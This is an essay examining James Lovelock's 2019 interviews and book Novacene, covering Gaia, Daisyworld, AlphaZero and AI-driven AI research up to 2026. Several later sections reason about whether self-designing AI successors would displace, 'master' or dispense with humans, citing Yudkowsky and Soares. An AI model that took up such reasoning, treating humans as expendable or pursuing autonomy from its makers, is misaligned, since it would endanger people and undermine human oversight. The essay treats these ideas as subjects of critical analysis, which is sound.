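# James Lovelock's centenary interviews on Novacene and the machines that would succeed us

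## Lovelock, his book and the interviews of summer 2019

James Lovelock (1919–2022) was an English chemist, inventor and writer best known for the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that life and its surroundings form one system that keeps the Earth habitable. On 4 July 2019, three weeks before his hundredth birthday, Allen Lane published his last book, *Novacene: The Coming Age of Hyperintelligence*. In it he predicted that electronic beings descended from today's artificial intelligence would soon displace humans as the planet's leading intelligence, and he told his readers not to be depressed about it. He spent much of that summer explaining the prediction to journalists, most of whom visited him at home, in a former coastguard's cottage above Chesil Beach in Dorset. His answers sometimes differed from the book and from one interview to another.

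### An independent scientist

Lovelock graduated in chemistry from Manchester in 1941 and joined the National Institute for Medical Research in London, where he worked on burns, blood clotting and the freezing of living cells. The freezing work led to his most important instrument, the electron capture detector. *Happy 100th birthday, James Lovelock!*, by the Science Museum's Roger Highfield, recounts that he wanted to measure the damage freezing does to single cells and found the available gas analysis equipment too crude. He began developing the detector in the early 1950s. It can find chemicals at one part per trillion, about a thousand times more sensitive than anything then in use. In 1967 he used it on supposedly clean Atlantic air reaching the west of Ireland and found chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerator gases that turned out to destroy ozone. He later found them on a voyage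 towards the Antarctic. In 1987 governments agreed to phase them out.

He left the institute in 1961 and for the rest of his life worked mainly for himself. NASA paid him, Hewlett-Packard kept him on a retainer for 32 years, and he built gadgets for the British security services. He told Kate Mossman (2019) of the New Statesman that a freelancer needs only five sources of income. He disliked committees and peer review, and by 2019 he preferred to call himself an engineer. He came to artificial intelligence from outside the field, as he had to most of his subjects.

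Lovelock's work for NASA led to Gaia. The agency wanted to look for life on Mars with landers that would scoop up and test soil, but Lovelock argued that studying the atmosphere would give the answer more cheaply. The gases in Earth's air would react with one another and disappear if life did not keep replacing them. The Martian atmosphere is close to chemical equilibrium, so he concluded that the planet was lifeless.

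### The Gaia hypothesis and Daisyworld

If life maintains the air, it may maintain other things too. Lovelock developed this idea in the 1970s with the American biologist Lynn Margulis, and his neighbour, the novelist William Golding, suggested naming it after Gaia, the Greek earth goddess. In *Gaia 2.0*, Lenton and Latour give a careful modern version, in which living things are part of a planet-wide self-regulating system that has kept conditions habitable for about 3.5 billion years without any foresight by the organisms.

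That last clause is a reply to the main objection. Biologists including Richard Dawkins complained that Gaia was un-Darwinian, because natural selection needs a population of reproducing competitors and there is only one Earth, which has no offspring. Lovelock retorted that an organism four billion years old has no need to reproduce. This is witty, but it does not explain how the regulation arose or address the complaint by Stephen Jay Gould, another evolutionary biologist, that Gaia was a metaphor with no mechanism.

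Lovelock's proper reply was Daisyworld, a computer model he built with Andrew Watson in the early 1980s. It has a planet, a star whose output changes, and two kinds of daisy: black ones, which absorb light and warm their surroundings, and white ones, which reflect light and cool them. Both grow best at the same moderate temperature. When the star brightens and the planet grows too warm, white daisies spread because their patches are slightly cooler and so closer to that temperature. The planet then reflects more light and cools. When it grows too cold, black daisies have the advantage, and their spread warms it.

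Some simple physics shows how strong the effect can be. A planet without a greenhouse effect settles at the temperature where absorbed light equals emitted heat:

S(1 − A) = σT⁴

Here S is the average starlight reaching each square metre, A is the fraction reflected, T is the temperature in kelvin and σ is a physical constant. Suppose that white daisies reflect 75% of the light and black ones 25%, and that each kind covers half the ground, so that A is 0.5. If the planet starts at 22°C and the star brightens by 10%, the planet warms by about 7°C if nothing else changes. To cancel that warming, A has to rise only to about 0.545, which means that white daisies must expand from 50% of the ground to 59%. The daisies need no knowledge of the planet for this to happen. They can offset at most a doubling of the starlight, because A cannot exceed 0.75 even when white daisies cover all the ground.

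The model shows that regulation without planning is possible, but not that the Earth works this way. In Daisyworld, the trait that helps the individual flower also happens to help the planet, and nothing guarantees that this is true of real organisms. Some evidence comes from ocean algae, which release a sulphur gas that researchers have linked to the formation of cooling clouds. Ford Doolittle, an early critic who now works on reconciling Gaia with Darwin, told Mossman that the original hypothesis was "remarkably naive", but that a trained evolutionary biologist would never have thought of it, so the lack of training was probably a good thing.

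By 2019 scientists were much more receptive to Gaia than they had been in the 1970s. *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says* (Powell, 2019) quotes the physicist Paul Davies, who called the idea useful for stressing that biological and geological cycles are coupled. *Novacene* depends on the stronger claim that life actively holds the planet's temperature down, which a reader can doubt while accepting that the cycles are coupled.

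### What the book argues and how it came about

*Novacene* argues that the Anthropocene, the age of planet-wide human influence that began with Thomas Newcomen's steam engine in 1712, is giving way to the Novacene. Lovelock sees the first signs of the new age in programs such as AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. He predicts that such programs will lead to electronic beings that design themselves and think thousands of times faster than people. He calls these beings cyborgs, although the word usually means a mixture of human and machine. In his account, they will have reason to keep organic life going, humans included, because they too will need a cool planet. He expects humans to lose first place, but to have passed on the ability to understand the cosmos.

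Lovelock had help with the book's prose from Bryan Appleyard, a journalist and friend since 1988, who describes the process in *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia*, an essay for the magazine Noema. Lovelock had produced a 55,000-word text so odd that it baffled his publisher, who sent it to Appleyard. Appleyard's first thought was that the author might be deranged. The publisher was anxious and time was short, and over three months Appleyard "shortened, clarified and organized the text, added some poetry". The finished book is 160 pages long. Accounts of his share vary a little. The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock* describes the book as written with Appleyard, while Appleyard, in *A tribute to my friend James Lovelock*, says only that he helped finish it.

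Because of the added poetry, anyone quoting the book can't be sure the words are Lovelock's. Several of the summer's articles, for example, repeat its line about handing "the gift of knowing" to new beings, which either Lovelock or Appleyard could have written.

Appleyard also wrote one of the main newspaper profiles of Lovelock that summer. Under the words "full disclosure", he told readers that he was an old friend of Lovelock's and had helped with the book, though he did not think this made him biased. The New Zealand Herald reprinted the piece. It probably appeared first in The Times, since Appleyard's Noema essay cites The Times for a remark on nuclear power that is also in the profile. The profile is valuable for its direct quotations, but it is much weaker as support for the book's account of Lovelock's views, because Appleyard shaped both. The Noema essay, which dates from when Lovelock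 was 101, needs similar care because it presents as recent a remark about keeping the Earth cool that had already appeared in nearly the same words in the 2019 profile.

Lovelock gave interviewers different reasons for writing *Novacene*. In *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth’s Future*, a Discover magazine Q&A by Powell (2019), he said he had written it partly for money, "to help our survival as a family". He added that he had also been wondering where the idea of a self-regulating planet would lead. Highfield reports that he was irritated by Hollywood's picture of AI in films such as *Terminator*. Lovelock said something similar in BBC Science Focus' *James Lovelock*, where he called the idea of robots taking over the planet nonsense, though he allowed that Hollywood was wonderful entertainment. These reasons are compatible, but the irritation shows more clearly in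 the book, since he spends much of it arguing that the machines will not want a war.

### The interviews

Lovelock gave fewer interviews that summer than the number of articles suggests. James Lloyd, a staff writer at BBC Science Focus, visited him in Dorset, and the magazine used the interview both in print and in its Science Focus Podcast episode *What can the father of Gaia theory tell us about our future?* (2019). Corey Powell did much the same with his pieces for NBC News and Discover. Both include Lovelock's comparison of humans facing cyborgs to a dog trying to understand a genius, and his remark that past the age of a hundred only optimism is worth having. Powell also quotes from the book in the NBC piece, usually marking those quotations with "writes" rather than the "says" he uses for the interview.

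Powell's two versions also show how speech is tidied for print. In Discover, Lovelock says that humans would be to cyborgs as animals are to plants, which is backwards. The NBC article has the comparison in the right order.

He also told two visitors opposite things about his pacifism. He had been a conscientious objector in the Second World War, and he told Appleyard that he had never stopped being a pacifist. But he told Mossman that he doubted he had ever really had pacifist principles, except to please his mother. He had recently been ill for most of two years, and he blamed the opiates his doctors had given him for damaging his memory for dates. The interviews still have value, but a single remark in one of them is weak evidence of a settled view. He would probably have agreed, since when Prospect asked him to name one thing he had changed his mind about, he replied that he did it too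 often to single one out.

Three of Lovelock's appearances left little published record. The BBC's page for Mishal Husain's interview with him on the Today programme, *James Lovelock on the future of AI and climate change*, has three sentences of description and no transcript. Gaia Vince's conversation with him was one item in BBC Radio 4's *Lovelock at 100; Hydrothermal vents and antibiotic resistance in the environment*, whose summary mentions his work and the origins of Gaia but not AI. The third appearance was at a conference in his honour at Exeter. The Geological Society's *Lovelock Centenary* notice advertised an interview and a question session with him, and the University of Exeter's *Professor Tim Lenton, Director of the Global Systems Institute* confirms that Lenton interviewed him live before "a rapt audience" but does not report what he said. An interview with New Scientist is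 better documented, through long quotations in Mind Matters' *Our AI Overlords Will Save Earth, Says Prominent Scientist* (2019). Mind Matters belongs to a centre that defends human exceptionalism, and its writer is plainly unsympathetic.

| Date in 2019 | Outlet | Interviewer | Form | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July | Science Focus Podcast | James Lloyd | 32-minute podcast | Life, career and the book |
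| July | BBC Science Focus | James Lloyd | Printed questions and answers | The cyborgs, Gaia, Mars |
| Early July | BBC Today programme | Mishal Husain | Radio interview | AI and climate change |
| July, before the birthday | New Scientist, in Mind Matters | Not named | Interview, in extracts | AlphaGo as the start of life; Mars |
| July, before the birthday | Newspaper profile by Appleyard | Bryan Appleyard | Profile | The book and his life |
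| July, before the birthday | Science Museum (Highfield) | Roger Highfield | Video and article | Career, inventions, the book |
| 25 July | The Economist | Unsigned | Book review with a visit | The book; intuition against logic |
| Around 26 July | BBC Radio 4 | Gaia Vince | Item in a radio programme | How he came to Gaia |
| 29–31 July | Exeter conference (University of Exeter) | Tim Lenton | Live interview | His centenary; answers not reported |
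| After the birthday | New Statesman (Mossman) | Kate Mossman | Profile | His life, Gaia's critics, climate |
| Undated | Prospect | Not named | Short questionnaire | Personal questions; one on humanity's fate |
| 25 August | NBC News (Powell) | Corey Powell | Article | The cyborgs and the end of organic life |
| 14 September | Discover (Powell) | Corey Powell | Questions and answers | The same, with his motives |

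The table omits the Guardian's birthday news story because it was not a separate interview but a report on the Science Museum's video, leading with Lovelock's remarks about asteroids. Kenneth Cukier, one of the Economist's editors, may have written its unsigned article about a visit to Lovelock, since a photograph with Cukier's later tribute, *In respect to Gaia*, shows him interviewing Lovelock.

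Lovelock also spoke in public before the book came out. In March 2019, aged 99, he discussed the climate with the scientists Chris Rapley and Helen Czerski in front of a Cambridge audience, and the University of Cambridge's recording of the evening is titled *Climate Change*. An earlier appearance on the Today programme, in August 2018, is more important and is easy to confuse with Husain's interview. Griffin (2018), in *Environmental expert James Lovelock says humans may have had their day*, reports him saying then that AI-based forms of life would before long "take over and run the planet for heaven knows how long". He said this eleven months before publication and almost certainly before Appleyard's three months of editing, so at least the central prediction was Lovelock's own.

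## What he said the successors would be

### Why "cyborg", and why "evolution"

Lovelock disliked the word "machine" for the beings he expected and preferred "cyborg", short for cybernetic organism, which Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline coined in 1960. In a passage of *Novacene* reposted on his birthday as *James Lovelock at 100* (2019), he defines a cyborg as an organism as self-sufficient as a person but built from engineered materials. It could be as small as a microbe or as big as an elephant. Clynes and Kline were writing about astronauts with devices attached to their bodies, which is closer to the usual sense of a mixture of human and machine. Lovelock still used the word, to stress that the new beings would come from Darwinian evolution, as people did.

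He objected to "takeover" for the same reason. "This isn't a takeover of the world, it's an evolution," he told Appleyard, adding that when mammals appeared, the things that already existed carried on existing. But he had used the words "take over" himself in the 2018 radio interview that Griffin reported. Calling the change "evolution" also doesn't rule out a takeover, because species often displace other species by evolving.

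The process he describes is also probably not Darwinian. He told Appleyard that natural selection was the driving force and that nobody could avoid it, and he told BBC Science Focus that among cyborgs, as elsewhere, whatever leaves the most progeny will succeed. But in the book he writes that a much faster "intentional selection" will replace natural selection, with the beings correcting errors as soon as they find them. Natural selection needs those errors for variation, so the process is closer to engineering, which the beings would carry out on themselves.

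Lovelock thought electronic life could not start without help, because nature supplies no ultrafine wires of pure, unbroken metal and some organic species has to make the first ones. In a second passage from the book, published in Nautilus as *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), he adds that if such life could assemble itself easily, it would have filled the universe by now, yet we see no sign of it. He therefore calls humans the cyborgs' parents. Appleyard writes in his profile that the cyborgs will nevertheless not be our children, although the book he had helped to edit calls them "our offspring" and "our new children". He probably meant that they would soon stop resembling us.

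### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

Lovelock's evidence that all this had started came from one company, DeepMind. In October 2015 its program AlphaGo beat a professional at Go after learning partly from human games and partly from its own. Two years later DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which used no human games. Lovelock thought this was a much bigger step, because the program had taught itself. Highfield mistakenly credits AlphaGo with learning three games in a day; it was AlphaZero that did this.

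Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, explain how AlphaZero learned. A neural network looks at a position and produces a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of the final result, v. A search procedure uses both to explore promising lines, and arrives at its own, better set of move probabilities, π. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends with a result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce

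l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term shrinks as the network predicts game results better, and the second shrinks as its initial estimates of moves get closer to the search results. The last term keeps the parameters from growing too large. The adjusted network plays the next games, and the process repeats for 700,000 steps. AlphaZero began with random moves and overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours. In a 100-game match, it won 28 games and drew the rest.

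The result was remarkable, but it does not justify Lovelock's description in the book, "close to absolute autonomy from its human makers". DeepMind's staff chose the games, supplied the rules, wrote the formula above and provided 5,000 specialised chips to generate the practice games. AlphaZero could not change any of this. DeepMind also trained a separate copy for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

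AlphaZero's training was less like natural selection than AlphaGo Zero's. A new version of AlphaGo Zero could replace the current best only by winning 55% of the games between them, which is at least a little like survival of the fittest. DeepMind dropped this contest for AlphaZero and kept adjusting a single network.

### A separate kingdom of life

Lovelock expected people and machines to stay separate, unlike the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects them to merge. When Powell asked why in an interview for Discover, Lovelock cited his old collaborator Lynn Margulis. He said she had worked out that the kingdoms of life formed through endosymbiosis, in which one organism lives inside another and the two become a single organism. Animals and plants both descend from such unions but then evolved very differently, and Lovelock thought of cyborgs as another kingdom.

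The argument is strange because endosymbiosis is a merger. Mitochondria, which power animal cells, descend from free-living bacteria, as do chloroplasts, which capture light in plant cells. Lovelock dated these mergers to about 700 million years ago, though biologists date them to more than a billion years ago. Margulis's theory suggests that major new forms of life can begin when unlike organisms combine, which is closer to Kurzweil's view than to Lovelock's. Lovelock needed a reason why electronic life would diverge without merging first, and he didn't give Powell one.

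Some of his other remarks also allow for a merger. In the book the cyborgs "will not, at first, be separate from us", and he told Science Focus that people would start to produce a more efficient communication system for their own brains. Noema's *From Gaia To The Wired Hive*, an article accompanying Appleyard's 2020 essay, goes further, attributing to him the prediction that machines will "fuse with humans". Appleyard's essay contains no such prediction, and Lovelock's own answer to Discover is better evidence of what he thought.

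### Ten thousand times faster

Lovelock said that cyborgs would think 10,000 times faster than people, and that people already think and act 10,000 times faster than plants. He repeated this number more often than any other that summer. At this rate, a cyborg would do as much thinking in a day as a person does in about 27 years, and as much in a second as a person does in nearly three hours.

He explained the number to Science Focus by saying that signals travel about 10,000 times more slowly along neurons than along copper wire. The real ratio is far larger. The fastest human nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second and the slowest at about one, while signals in a copper cable travel at about 200 million metres a second. Copper is therefore about two million times faster than the fastest nerves and 200 million times faster than the slowest. In the book he says more carefully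 that cyborgs could in theory think a million times faster than people, but that 10,000 times is the practical figure. A million is about right for the ratio between copper and fast nerves. In the interview he seems to have used the practical figure for thinking speed as if it were the ratio of signal speeds.

The book also mixes up the two figures. He writes that a newly built cyborg would come alive in about an hour, while a child takes many months to sense the world. That fits the figure of 10,000, since a year divided by 10,000 is 53 minutes. But he also writes that a flight to Australia would be 10,000 times more boring for a cyborg and would seem to last about 3,000 years. At 10,000 times human speed, a one-day flight would seem to last 27 years. It would seem to last about 3,000 years at a million times human speed. He also calls a femtosecond, a quadrillionth of a second, a million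 million times faster than a one-second response, but the correct figure is a thousand million million.

In his Noema essay, Appleyard illustrated the speed by suggesting that such a mind could digest all human thought since the first settlements, 12,000 years ago, in minutes. This does not follow from any speed Lovelock proposed:

| Speed compared with a person | Thought held in one day | Time to think through 12,000 years |
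|---|---|---|
| 10,000 times | 27 years | 1.2 years |
| 1 million times | 2,700 years | 4.4 days |
| 630 million times | 1.7 million years | 10 minutes |

Even the table understates how much human thought there has been, since it counts 12,000 years as one person's train of thought when billions of people have been thinking. Many copies reading in parallel could get through the written record quickly, but Lovelock's claim was about how fast each one would think.

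Faster thought is not necessarily better thought, because a poor method run 10,000 times faster mostly produces the same mistakes sooner. Lovelock himself quotes the figures for AlphaZero, which examined 80,000 chess positions a second while Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero won because it was much better at choosing which positions to examine, an ability Lovelock called a form of intuition. Speed does help a good thinker, and Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero gained more from extra time per move than Stockfish did.

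Lovelock's two favourite comparisons illustrate different things, speed and intelligence. In his telling, plants differ from people in speed. The dog that cannot understand a genius reacts about as quickly as its owner, and more time would not help it understand. Although Lovelock argues only for the difference in speed, in the book he moves between the two ideas without remark, and beings who think 10,000 times faster are soon "millions of times more intelligent".

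### Spheres, floating beings or no form at all

Lovelock's descriptions of the cyborgs varied between interviews. He told Science Focus that they would be "biological entities" without neurons, and that he pictured them, if he pictured them at all, as floating, very light and perhaps transparent. He told Appleyard that he saw them "entirely speculatively, as spheres". He mentioned spheres to Powell too, but when pressed he said it was "entirely possible they would have no form at all". In the Discover version of their conversation, Powell suggested that the beings could exist purely inside computers, and Lovelock, who had chosen only one form to write about, replied that this was a good point.

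None of this should count heavily against him. He always presented the pictures as guesses, and all of them are compatible with his one firm statement, that cyborgs would not look like people. He was using "biological" to mean "alive", though it is a strange word for something made of engineered materials.

The concession about virtual beings is more significant. The new kingdom of life he imagined for NBC would fill every niche on the planet, which suggests bodies that have to feed, move about and reproduce. A program in a data centre does none of these in the ordinary sense. People build and power its hardware, and can copy it as quickly as any other file. It still has to run on a physical machine, so the Earth's conditions would still affect it, but its interests might be unlike those of a floating sphere. Lovelock told Powell that its significance would depend on what powers it had, and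 took the matter no further.

### When it begins and how long it lasts

When Science Focus asked when the Novacene would begin, Lovelock said, "It already has begun," and gave AlphaGo as the sign. When asked when hyperintelligent beings would be living among us, he said this was "very difficult to predict", because evolution is slow now but might suddenly become millions of times faster. The two answers are consistent if the age starts with the ancestors of the cyborgs and the cyborgs come later. His reply to Discover is harder to reconcile with them. Powell asked whether the Novacene could emerge within another century, and Lovelock answered "if it does", as though it had not started.

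Lovelock was vague about when the successors began. He told Appleyard that "Marconi started it", meaning the radio signals that Guglielmo Marconi sent across the Atlantic in 1901, and in *Novacene* he writes that even a thermostat has a degree of autonomy.

Only two of the summer's pieces give a date for the cyborgs' arrival. Appleyard opens his profile by saying that they will rule the world by the end of this century, and Highfield writes that in the book Lovelock has machines outperforming people by then. Powell, who had also read the book, complains that Lovelock never defines "soon" and that it could mean decades or millennia. Lovelock may well have said or accepted the end-of-century date, but no direct quotation from that summer supports it.

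The estimates of how long the Novacene will last are even further apart. Powell's NBC article gives it a billion years or so, until the Sun makes the Earth unbearable even for electronic life. Appleyard's essay, a year later, gives it about a century, because change will be so rapid in a world run by cyborgs. Both figures are paraphrases. One possible explanation for the shorter figure is that cyborgs thinking 10,000 times faster than humans would fit a million years of thought into a century, which is closer to the length of a normal geological epoch. But a Novacene that short would also mean that something follows it, whereas Lovelock told Powell that it would probably be the last era of life on Earth. In 2018 he had used the phrase "for heaven knows how long", which is probably his best estimate.

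David Grinspoon, an astrobiologist who admires the Gaia hypothesis, thought such predictions were premature. He told Powell that nobody knows how this will unfold "because we don't know how brains work or what ...", and that specific predictions about AI depend on untested answers to those questions. This uncertainty is a serious problem for Lovelock's claim that cyborgs will be self-aware and will carry on the work of understanding the cosmos, but much less of one for his claim that they will outperform people. DeepMind did not need a theory of consciousness to build a program that beat Stockfish, and AI developers have since made great progress without one.

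### The AlphaZero route and AI in 2026

Lovelock thought that a new form of life would probably emerge "from something like AlphaZero", and that cyborgs, like AlphaZero, would "start from a blank slate". The leading systems of late 2026 are instead language models, which their developers first trained to predict enormous quantities of text, most of it written by people. These systems are therefore based on the human input that Lovelock was pleased to see disappear in 2017. This training lets people talk to them in ordinary language, although he had found negotiation between humans and cyborgs almost impossible to imagine.

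Developers now also use AlphaZero's method, reinforcement learning, at a later stage of training. A model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that this has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, much as the rules of chess settle who has won. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where success is slow to appear or difficult to define.

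Lovelock did better in predicting that the machines would design themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In one test, Claude has to make a small AI model's training code run faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster, and by April 2026 Claude was making it about 52 times faster on average. In another project, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety and designed every experiment themselves, though people had chosen the problem and decided how to score the results. Anthropic says it has not reached full recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs and develops its own successor without people.

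METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reached a similar conclusion after examining Anthropic for 11 weeks. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounted for roughly 80% of the current acceleration. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. They are also hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative.

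Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that for overall progress to double, AI must speed up researchers by much more, perhaps tenfold. Part of the progress comes from extra computing power, which quicker researchers don't supply, and new ideas need experiments, which take computing time however fast anyone thinks. She compares the effect to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for each day outside. Lovelock imagined the same thing with 10,000 days. In Cotra's simple model, the speed of algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of the gain in labour, so even a 10,000-fold gain would make it about 100 times faster, and less than that once the easy discoveries had been made.

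People still do most of the choosing. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares task lengths projected from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's records of how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the projections are 33 times longer than the tasks in OpenAI's records and 41 times longer than those in Google's. Even so, seven years after Lovelock's book came out, AI was already doing much of the work of building its successors, in a way he had not expected.

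## Why he thought they would need humans

Lovelock told readers that the climate gave them a reason not to fear beings so much faster than themselves. In a passage of *Novacene* that Nautilus published, he wrote that humans and machines will not go to war because they need each other: "Gaia will keep the peace." But he ended the passage by saying that without Gaia the cyborgs "would in no time be our masters". His reassurance depends on whether cyborgs would need organic life, and whether that would include people.

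### The argument in five steps

Lovelock never set the argument out formally, but the book and the interviews together give this:

1. The Sun is growing brighter and will eventually make the Earth too hot for life.
2. Electronic life, like organic life, cannot survive on an Earth much hotter than about 50°C.
3. Organic life cools the planet.
4. Cyborgs will therefore preserve organic life.
5. Humans are part of organic life, so cyborgs will preserve them too.

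Lovelock told BBC Science Focus that the new beings "will need us to regulate the climate", and that their own interests would make them help keep the planet cool. He was more modest about the human position with Appleyard: "We would be maintained, tolerated because of the useful things we do."

It is well established that stars like the Sun brighten as they age, by roughly 1% every 100 million years. The other steps in Lovelock's argument are harder to defend.

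### What happens at 50°C

According to Powell's NBC article, Lovelock said that neither humans nor cyborgs could tolerate more than about 50°C. This is wrong for electronics, since a laptop processor often runs at 80°C or more. Hot surroundings make a machine harder to cool, but human engineers can design for that, and cyborgs would presumably do it better.

The book gives a different and better reason. In *Gaia's Fever*, an extract from it, Lovelock explains that water vapour is a greenhouse gas. If the ocean surface reached the 40s Celsius, the extra vapour would trap heat and evaporate more water, which would trap still more heat. He puts the point of no return at an average of 47°C. After that the Earth would become like Venus, probably passing through a stage when steam under enormous pressure dissolved rock. No machine could live there, even if its chips tolerated heat well, so the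 limit depends on the planet and has little to do with what cyborgs are made of.

Lovelock obscures the runaway threshold by using nearly the same number for other temperatures. He notes that 47°C appeared on weather charts in the summer of 2018 and is close to the most that people can live with. He also describes a wartime experiment in which he and a colleague burned their own skin, and found that a copper rod at 50°C caused a burn in one minute, while lower temperatures caused none in five minutes. Unlike the local readings on a weather chart, the threshold refers to the average temperature of the whole Earth, which is now about 15°C. He accepts that this average is very unlikely to approach 47°C in the imaginable future.

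If Earth's average temperature reached 40°C, machines could keep working, but most people would die, because summer afternoons on land would be far hotter than the average. Cyborgs who cared only about avoiding runaway heating could let the planet warm by some 25°C before they had to worry. Lovelock suggests that 30°C might be a tipping point, which would cut this margin to 15°C, but that is still much more warming than human farming could survive. Humans and cyborgs would both want to avoid runaway heating like that on Venus, but they could disagree about how warm the planet should be below that point.

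### Trees, algae and people

Lovelock asked Appleyard to compare a slate roof with a nearby conifer on a hot day, to show that life cools its surroundings. The roof is much hotter because "the tree cools itself by evaporating water". Evaporation isn't the main way a planet cools, though, because the vapour releases its heat again when it condenses into cloud, and much of the heat has only moved. To cool the whole Earth, life has to make it reflect more sunlight or let more heat escape to space.

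The book's example of chalk is better. Living things take carbon dioxide out of the air, and some ocean algae lock it into shells that become chalk and limestone. Lovelock writes that if this carbon had returned to the air in geologically recent times, the Earth would be as hot and dead as Venus. Plants may also tolerate more heat than he assumed. Centauri Dreams' *The Long Afternoon of Earth* (2024) describes a paper that puts the limit for land plants at 65°C, a temperature that one grass survives in geothermal areas with the help of a fungus. If that is right, plants could keep cooling the Earth until runaway heating began.

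So a cyborg would have some reason to keep forests and algae, but people do none of this cooling. Meehan Crist, in *Our Cyborg Progeny* in the London Review of Books, finds it "not at all clear" that Gaia needs humans to control the climate and wonders whether the cyborgs would keep us out of nostalgia or a sense of humour.

Science Focus asked Lovelock why the cyborgs would need humans. He said that nobody can remove plants, because something has to capture sunlight and turn it into food. He then said that the human function was "more on the intelligence level than the metabolic level", but would have to continue.

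It is hard to see what human intelligence would add. At the speed Lovelock proposed, a cyborg could do a human adviser's eight-hour day of thinking in about three seconds. An hour's wait for a person's answer would feel to it like nearly 14 months. He might have meant that people would notice things cyborgs missed, since a slower and differently built mind can still have a good idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, reply to a similar suggestion in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that even if varied points of view were helpful, a superintelligence could get more variety for less energy by designing many different AI minds.

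People are also the main reason the planet is warming now, so a cyborg that wanted a cool Earth might be content with far fewer of them. Lovelock himself told Powell in the Discover interview that humans were making "pretty prideful mistakes leading to global heating", and that part of the problem was that there were too many of us. Four years earlier, he had told Newsweek that he could look with equanimity on something that reduced the population to about a billion.

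### Mirrors instead of forests

Lovelock expected cyborgs to cool the planet by geoengineering as well. He told Science Focus that they might put up mirrors to reflect sunlight and that such projects would be "well within their capability". If so, they would have less reason to keep even the forests.

Mossman describes a scheme by the astrophysicist Lowell Wood to launch giant wire meshes into space, which could stabilise the present climate by diverting 1% of sunlight. A 1% screen would also cancel about 100 million years of the Sun's brightening, and meshes five times as large would cancel about 500 million. This would be an enormous project for people, but perhaps not for beings who could design themselves and had hundreds of millions of years to finish it. Lovelock also told Mossman about a cheaper method, releasing about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide high in the atmosphere.

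Lovelock saw mirrors as an addition to organic cooling, and there are good reasons to have both. If the mirrors failed, the heat they had been blocking would return quickly. Mirrors also don't remove carbon dioxide. Life has helped regulate the climate for billions of years and repairs itself, so a cautious engineer would hesitate to scrap it. These arguments support keeping algae and trees as a backup, but they support keeping people only if people are somehow essential to the algae.

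The interviews do support the claim that humans would need the cyborgs. Lovelock told Science Focus that people would need them "very badly", and Mossman found him resigned to the idea that humans could not manage geoengineering without them. He may be right, but that would not give the cyborgs a reason to help.

### Five trillion years to wait

In the Discover interview, Powell asked whether even cyborgs would fail to survive the Sun. Lovelock answered that they think so fast that the time remaining "will seem an absolute eternity" to them, and they may not worry about something so distant.

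His own numbers make this a serious problem. If the Sun leaves the Earth habitable for another 500 million years, a cyborg thinking 10,000 times faster than a person would experience that as 5 trillion years, more than 350 times the age of the universe. Nearer dangers would also seem more distant, since a century of global warming would feel like a million years. A cyborg planning for the next three and a half days would be looking about as far ahead, in felt time, as a person planning for the next hundred years.

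Suppose a cyborg cares slightly less about each year it has to live through before something happens, by just one part in a million. No person is anywhere near as patient as this. But it lives through 10,000 felt years in every calendar year, so the weight it gives to an event t calendar years away is

w = e^(−0.01t)

An event a century away keeps about 37% of its weight, and one a thousand years away keeps about 0.005%. The overheating of the Earth 500 million years from now counts for nothing.

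Cyborgs might not be impatient in this way. A being that expects to live indefinitely could care equally about every calendar year, however long each one felt. Unlike an impatient cyborg, it would have a reason to keep the Earth cool. But it would also have 500 million years to replace the forests with something it preferred, so it would have no reason to keep relying on organic life for the cooling.

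Lovelock's best reply is in the book, which gives the risk of accidents as the main reason for keeping the Earth cool. He compares the Earth to himself at 99, when a shock that a younger person could survive might kill him. An asteroid strike or a huge volcanic eruption could disable the life that removes carbon dioxide, and a planet that was already warm might never recover. Such an accident could happen next year, so the cyborgs could not put the problem off.

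The risk of an asteroid strike is a much better motive for keeping the biosphere than the ageing Sun, though Lovelock overstates the danger. He writes that strikes have become more frequent over the last 290 million years, so that we are three times more likely to be hit than the dinosaurs were. But dinosaurs first appeared less than 250 million years ago, so they lived with the higher rate too. Impacts like the one that killed them come perhaps once in 100 million years, which cyborgs would experience as a trillion years. Cyborgs could also deflect an asteroid, which seems easier than maintaining a biosphere in case one arrives.

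### What he had said in 2015 and 2016

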